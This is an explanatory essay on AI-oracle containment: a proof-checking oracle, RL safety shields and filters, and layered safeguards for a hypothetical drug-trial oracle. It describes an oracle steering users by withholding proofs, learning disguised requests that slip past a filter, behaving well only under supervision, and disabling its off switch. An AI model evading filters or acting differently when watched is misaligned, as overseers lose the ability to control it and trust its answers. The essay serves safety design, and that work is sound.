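In Alice's final design, people choose a theorem in advance and state it in the language of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. The oracle writes a proof. A simple program, the verifier, checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, and outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the equipment, so nobody reads the proof. Bob agrees that this system "might actually work".

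The design combines a filter with a hard action space. The oracle can write a proof of any length, but only one bit leaves the box. Unlike the 101 buttons, this interface also gives people a reason to believe the answer. An oracle with buttons can press 5 even if its own estimate for the drug is different, whereas this oracle can get a 1 for a theorem only by producing a valid proof. People can therefore rely on a 1 even if they know nothing about the oracle's motives.

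It also avoids the drawback Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom noted, because the verifier doesn't need to be intelligent. The oracle does the hard work of finding the proof, and the verifier only applies fixed rules to each line. A proof could still exploit a bug in the verifier, but people can check a short program far more thoroughly than they can check a language model.

Undecidability is no obstacle either. Although no program can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether a proof exists, checking a written proof is routine, and the verifier rejects anything that fails the check.

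The guarantee applies only to a 1. A 0 could mean that the statement is false, that it has no proof from these axioms, that the oracle failed to find a proof or that it chose not to give one. Suppose the drug company is choosing between two infusion pumps and asks for a proof that each pump's software can never exceed the maximum dose. If both are safe but the oracle gives a proof for only one, the company will probably buy that pump. The oracle cannot get an unsafe program approved, but it can steer the company among the safe ones by withholding proofs.

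The company can make this harder by also asking for a proof that the software can exceed the dose. One of the two statements must be provable for a program with finitely many states. If the oracle proves neither, the company knows the oracle has failed or refused, and can investigate before buying anything.

A comment on the page compares the design to a good SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Many practical problems can take this form, including scheduling and circuit design. Another comment points out that users can recover a whole solution from one-bit answers by asking whether any solution starts with 1, then whether any starts with 0, and so on. A schedule with 500 yes-or-no decisions would take at most 1,000 questions. But if many schedules work, an oracle that sometimes refuses to answer can influence which one users get.

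Bob's main objection is that the safe version is useless. Alice suggests asking whether the axioms can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Bob replies that researchers in his own field, AI safety, rarely know which theorem they want to prove, and that having the box all along would have put them ahead by perhaps a month. When Alice proposes letting the oracle suggest theorems, Bob objects that this would give it a lot of room to influence how people design future AI systems. The page concludes that an AI restricted enough to be much safer often has no obvious use.

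Bob asks whether the oracle could protect the world from other dangerous AI systems, which is a far higher standard than most users need. The oracle would be valuable to anyone who can state a precise claim and would act differently if they knew it was true, even without seeing the proof. Engineers could ask whether a chip design matches its specification or whether a program can ever reach a forbidden state. The answer would be only as good as their formal description, since a proof about a pump's software doesn't cover a faulty valve.

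The drug company's original question is outside its scope. Whether a drug will pass its trial depends on patients, and no proof from the axioms of set theory can settle that. The company could ask for a proof that a forecast follows from a particular statistical model and the existing data, but it would still have to decide whether to trust the model.

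## Restricting answers during training, after it, or by several methods at once

The drug company can switch on its filter before it trains the oracle or after training is over. Even if the rule and the software are identical, the two resulting oracles may behave differently. A filter that runs during training changes the consequences of each answer, and the oracle learns from those consequences, whereas a filter added later has to correct an oracle that learned to answer without it.

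Most of the evidence comes from robots and games, where researchers call such a device a shield or a safety filter.

### Shields before and after the choice

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a shield from a safety rule and a rough model of how the surroundings can behave. In one example, a 100-litre hot water tank must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the inlet valve is open, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds at a time. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because waiting until the tank is full would be too late to prevent an overflow.

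A preemptive shield gives the learning system a list of safe actions at each step, and the system picks one. This works like the oracle's 101 buttons, except that the list can change from step to step. A post-posed shield acts after the system has chosen, letting safe actions through and replacing unsafe ones, much like a filter with a default answer.

With a post-posed shield, the designers also have to decide what the system should learn about an action the shield replaced. They can punish the proposal, which teaches the system to avoid the action without ever carrying it out. Or they can give the proposal the reward the replacement earned, but then the system has no reason to stop proposing it. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases, because even punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy will never choose unsafe actions.

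The system can also submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield takes the first safe one. In one test, a robot on a 15 × 9 grid had to visit two regions without hitting a wall or another moving robot. Only the version that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the best route. An oracle could also submit three ranked drafts, but if the filter is fallible, a manipulative oracle would have three chances per question to get an answer past it.

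### When the two shields give the same behaviour

Let φ(o) be the answer that the reader receives when the oracle writes o. Adapted to a single answer, the definition of a perfect filter from Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, has two conditions:

1. φ(o) is always in the permitted set L.
2. φ(o) = o whenever o is already in L.

The reader then receives only members of L, and the oracle can have any member of L delivered by writing it. It follows that

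max R(φ(o)) over all o = max R(o) over o in L.

The best result available with replacement is therefore the same as with buttons. If a single permitted answer is best, a fully trained oracle gets that answer to the reader under both designs. With replacement, though, it may write a different answer. If 100 is the best answer and the interface turns 250 into 100, the oracle does equally well by writing either number. Even a small punishment for replaced answers would make writing 100 the better choice.

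Oh and colleagues prove a similar result for systems that act over many steps, where the filter must also keep the system from entering situations with no safe way out. A system that learns with a perfect filter, and keeps it afterwards, can eventually do as well as the best policy that never breaks the rule. In their tests on simulated robots, the filtered systems broke no rules during training and by the end performed at least as well as unfiltered ones. The proof requires a filter that never blocks a safe action, which is easy to build for a rule like "a whole percentage" but very hard for one like "no advice".

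The designs differ while the oracle is still learning. Suppose it writes "72%" in 60% of cases, "70%" in 10% and disallowed text in the other 30%. Masking the disallowed text raises the probabilities of the two forecasts to 85.7% and 14.3%. A filter that substitutes "no forecast available" leaves them at 60% and 10%, and the reader gets no forecast in the remaining 30% of cases. A filter that requests new drafts until one passes gives the same probabilities as the mask if the drafts are independent.

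Replacement can also make learning harder. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes "action aliasing", which happens when a safeguard moves unsafe actions to the nearest safe one. Many unsafe actions then lead to the same safe action and earn the same reward. If the highest allowed answer were 100, the safeguard would replace both 101 and 9,000 with 100, and the oracle couldn't learn from the reward that 101 was closer to the limit.

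### Adding a shield after training

Adding a shield only after training can worsen performance. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compared shields applied during training with shields added afterwards on several control problems. In one, a car had to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. The table gives the average cost, where lower is better, and how often the shield intervened.

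| When the shield was active | How it chose among safe replacements | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training and use | Not applicable | 6,912 | Not applicable |
| Use only | At random | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Use only | To minimise interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Use only | To minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Use only | By the trained system's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |

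The system trained with the shield had a 39% lower cost than the one that got the shield later and used random replacements. Choosing the replacements more carefully recovered only about 5%. Brorholt and colleagues explain that a system trained without the shield may learn a strategy that conflicts with it, so each correction disrupts that strategy. They also trained systems without a shield, penalising safety violations instead. Larger penalties made these systems safer but did not guarantee safety.

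How much a late shield reduces performance also depends on what it substitutes for unsafe actions. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system to cross a small grid and then put new obstacles in its way. A shield that replaced every unsafe move with "stop" prevented collisions, but the system stood in front of the obstacle indefinitely. Their own shield used a model of the grid to predict how its corrections would affect the route. Predicting one step ahead, it got the system to the goal in about 6% more steps than the shortest path. In another grid, where a gate blocked the way until the third step, the "stop" shield happened to be optimal.

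For an oracle, answering "No forecast available" is the equivalent of stopping. If the oracle has learned to end every forecast with a suggestion, a filter against advice added after training will block all its answers, even though the numbers may be fine. The company would do better to replace each blocked answer with just its number. Rounding that is added after training does almost no harm.

### Removing a shield after training

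Taking a shield away causes the opposite problem. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained systems to play a two-player version of Snake. A player can win by eating all its apples first or by cutting off the other snake, and the rewards encouraged risky attempts at the latter. The shield blocked moves that were too likely to end in a collision. Two of the systems also lost 100 points for each blocked move. One had a strict shield that blocked moves with more than a 1% risk of collision, and the other had a lenient shield that allowed a risk of up to 50%.

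| Training | Wins in 1,000 games, shield off | Wins in 1,000 games, shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield and penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield and penalties | 741 | 925 |

How the systems had been trained made little difference while the shield was on. When it was turned off, the system trained without a shield did best, because it had crashed in training and learned from the crashes. The shield had kept the others from having that experience, and penalties for blocked moves only partly made up for it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that those penalties were hard to learn from because they applied to moves that might cause a collision later, not to the collision itself. Huang and Ontañón's game-playing agents depended on their mask in a similar way.

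A system trained without a shield doesn't always learn caution, however. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in one grid environment with a moving adversary, the unshielded system never learned an effective way to avoid being caught. An oracle's designers may also be unable to tolerate the mistakes that such learning requires.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot with both a filter and a safety reward, and could then remove the filter. In simulation, the filter corrected the robot's unsafe movements, while the reward depended on how safe its proposed movements were before correction. The real robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. This reward was graded, whereas the Snake penalty was 100 points for every blocked move, which may be one reason the results differ. For an oracle, designers could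 easily grade a violation such as too many decimal places, but they have no comparable scale for manipulation.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy trained with a filter may come to rely on it, and describes another option in which the policy also learns from the filter's corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that robot policies learn to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid unnecessary overrides. This helps only if the filter correctly identifies danger, since an oracle could also avoid overrides through manipulation that the filter misses.

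### Which learning algorithms respond to being overridden?

Whether a system learns to avoid overrides depends partly on its learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this by extending the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. The standard model consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, rewards, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. Langlois and Everitt add a function

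P_A(a | π, s),

which is the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the system's policy is π. Without interference, this equals π(a | s). Under a mask, it is zero for disallowed actions, and the others are scaled up. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who examines what the system would do in other situations before letting it act.

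Algorithms that reach the same solution in the standard model can reach different ones here:

- Q-learning estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best next action. The estimate assumes that the system will be free to take that next action, so Q-learning finds the policy that would be best if nobody interfered.
- Sarsa uses a particular next action in place of the best one. In the "virtual" version, the algorithm draws that action from the system's own policy, and the result is the same as for Q-learning. In the "empirical" version, it uses the action that actually happened. The system then takes future overrides into account but ignores the possibility of an override now.
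- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most. Overrides affect earnings, so the search favours policies that avoid costly ones in any way that works.

Langlois and Everitt tested this in a small game. The system first chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. Doing the task properly earns a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in each case. Before the system acts in reality, a supervisor checks what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the task, which gives a reward of −3.

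| Algorithm | Preferred setting | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Does the task properly | Exploits | 2.7 |

(The averages follow from the rules of the game. A system that always chose reality and did the task properly would earn 1.8.)

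Each algorithm's 100 training runs all gave the same policy. Q-learning kept getting caught by the supervisor and never adjusted. Empirical Sarsa avoided the supervisor by preferring the simulation. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well only where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low scores, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious.

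Ignoring overrides has a drawback too. In another game, the system could drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves became random. The algorithms that avoided the whisky disabled their off switch, while those that left the switch alone drank the whisky, because they ignored every kind of interference with their actions.

### An oracle whose answers are sometimes blocked

Suppose the drug company trains its oracle with a filter running, and a blocked answer gets no reward. An answer that openly asks for patient records would get more reward than an honest forecast if it reached the reader, but the filter usually blocks it. The filter blocks disguised requests much less often.

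| Answer | Reward if delivered | Chance of being blocked | Average reward with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast | 0.7 | 0% | 0.70 |
| Open request | 1.0 | 95% | 0.05 |
| Disguised request | 0.9 | 10% | 0.81 |

An algorithm that ignores overrides learns to make the open request, which the filter blocks 95% of the time, so the company soon notices. An algorithm that takes overrides into account learns to make the disguised request, which gets through 90% of the time. The second oracle is much worse for the reader because far more of its requests get through, but it looks much better in the filter's log because fewer are blocked.

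The result also depends on which answer the training software records. If it records the delivered answer, a blocked request gets no score, and the few requests that get through score 1.0. If it records what the oracle wrote, together with the reward that followed, the filter becomes part of the environment, and even Q-learning would learn to avoid being blocked. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can use this choice to make Q-learning avoid the whisky.

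The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to take every action infinitely often during training. If the filter always blocks a certain answer and the software records only delivered answers, the oracle never learns what that answer would earn. It may or may not keep writing the answer, depending on its earlier habits, so the company shouldn't assume training has removed the tendency.

An oracle rewarded over several questions could also steer the conversation towards topics where the filter is weak, much as empirical Sarsa preferred the simulation. Short episodes remove that incentive.

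It is uncertain how far these results carry over to language models. The proofs cover algorithms that store a value for every state and action in a table, but developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of answers directly. Langlois and Everitt tried one simple method of this kind, REINFORCE, on a one-step problem in which the software tended to carry out whichever actions the policy made unlikely. REINFORCE settled on a different policy from all the other algorithms and earned the least reward, and they left the explanation to future work.

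Which text the update credits with the reward should matter for policy gradients as well. If an update credits the text that the model wrote with the reward it earned after filtering, it pushes the model, on average, towards whatever earns most with the filter in place, which in the example is the disguised request. Leaving blocked answers out of training would not reliably prevent this, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues found when they vetoed harmful conversations.

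If the company's filter can make mistakes, training the oracle with it therefore has both a benefit and a risk. The filter would probably block fewer answers, as the driving results suggest, but the oracle would also get practice at getting past it. A rule that software can check exactly doesn't carry this risk, so the company can safely have the 101 buttons in place from the start.

### Three safeguards that each miss 5%

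Designers often hope that several imperfect safeguards will together be nearly perfect. If three filters each miss 5% of manipulative answers, and their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or 0.0125%, which is one in 8,000. If all three miss exactly the same answers, the share is still 5%, or one in 20, and the second and third filters add nothing.

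Even a small shared blind spot accounts for most of the failures. Suppose that 1% of manipulative answers are of a kind that none of the three filters can recognise, and that the filters miss the rest independently, with each filter still missing 5% of all manipulative answers. About 1.01% then get past all three, around 80 times as many as if all their misses were independent. These figures also assume that the oracle isn't looking for the blind spot.

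The company can test whether the filters are independent by counting the manipulative answers that both miss. Among 1,000 manipulative test answers, two independent filters should both miss about 2 or 3, whereas two filters with the same blind spot would both miss 50. The test can reveal only blind spots that the test answers cover.

Extra filters also block more good answers. If each filter wrongly rejects 2% of good answers and their errors are independent, three filters together reject 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9% of them.

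Combining a hard action space, a penalty and a filter doesn't help against the 5% forecast that drives away the investors if all three enforce the same rule, so the safeguards need to cover different failures.

### A combined design for the drug-trial oracle

In one such combination, the interface delivers only a whole percentage, and the oracle earns reward only for answers that nobody reads, as in the counterfactual oracle. Before delivery, a separate program compares the forecast with a range based on similar drugs, and staff review any forecast outside that range.

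| Failure | Part that covers it |
|---|---|
| The oracle asks for patient records | Whole percentage |
| The oracle hides a message in decimal places | Whole percentage |
| The oracle answers 5% because a cancelled trial is easy to predict | Reward only for unread answers |
| A fault makes the oracle answer 5% for a drug whose range is 55% to 80% | Check before delivery |
| The oracle has acquired a goal of its own and lowers a forecast from 25% to 18%, within the range for that drug | None |
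| An honest forecast of 12% ends a trial that was worth running | None |
| The oracle spreads a message over many forecasts | None |

The lowered forecast is the most worrying of the failures that are not covered. It is only 7 points from the truth, but it falls below the 20% that the investors require. A narrower range would catch more such lies, but it would also delay more honest forecasts. If the company could trust a very narrow range, it would have little need for the oracle.

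The parts also have to work together. When people will read an answer, the oracle's reward is fixed at 0 before the check runs, so the oracle gains nothing by getting past it. If the company also ran the check on the hidden answers and scored only those that passed, the oracle could gain reward by getting past the check, so the company should score every hidden answer. It should also release all forecasts on a fixed date, so that investors can't treat a delay as bad news.

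Drug trials take so long that the company would have to train the oracle mainly on questions with faster results, such as early laboratory tests. It would have to hope that what the oracle learned from them carries over to questions about drug trials, because the design includes no way to check this.

### How failures come to light

People can find a gap in the permitted set by reading the list before anyone uses the oracle. Once the oracle is in use, the gap is hard to notice because every answer is valid and none triggers an alarm. Alshiekh and colleagues' shields offer a partial remedy. If the environment does something the shield's model rules out, such as a tank losing 3 litres in a second when the limit is 1, the designers know that the guarantee no longer holds. The drug company could similarly write down its assumption that investors will pay for the trial whatever the forecast, then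 check whether they do.

If a penalty teaches the oracle the wrong lesson, no list or log will record it, so the company has to look for it in the oracle's behaviour. Könighofer and colleagues paused training every 10,000 steps and played 1,000 games with the shield off. The shielded systems had earned more reward during training, and only these tests revealed how much they depended on the shield. The company could run similar tests on practice questions. But a good result is weaker evidence if the oracle can tell practice questions from real ones, as the policy that behaved well only in the simulation shows.

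A filter's mistakes leave records, but some are much easier to find than others. If the filter rejects a good answer, the reader is likely to complain, and staff can look up what it blocked. A manipulative answer that gets through looks like the other delivered answers. In the earlier filter example, one in about 1,940 delivered answers is manipulative, so a reviewer who reads 200 at random has about a 10% chance of reading one, and may not recognise it.

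The methods also differ in how easily the company can fix mistakes. It can remove an option from a menu in minutes and can update a filter without changing the oracle. If training taught the oracle the wrong lesson, the company has to train it again and repeat the tests, because the new training may have taught it a different wrong lesson.
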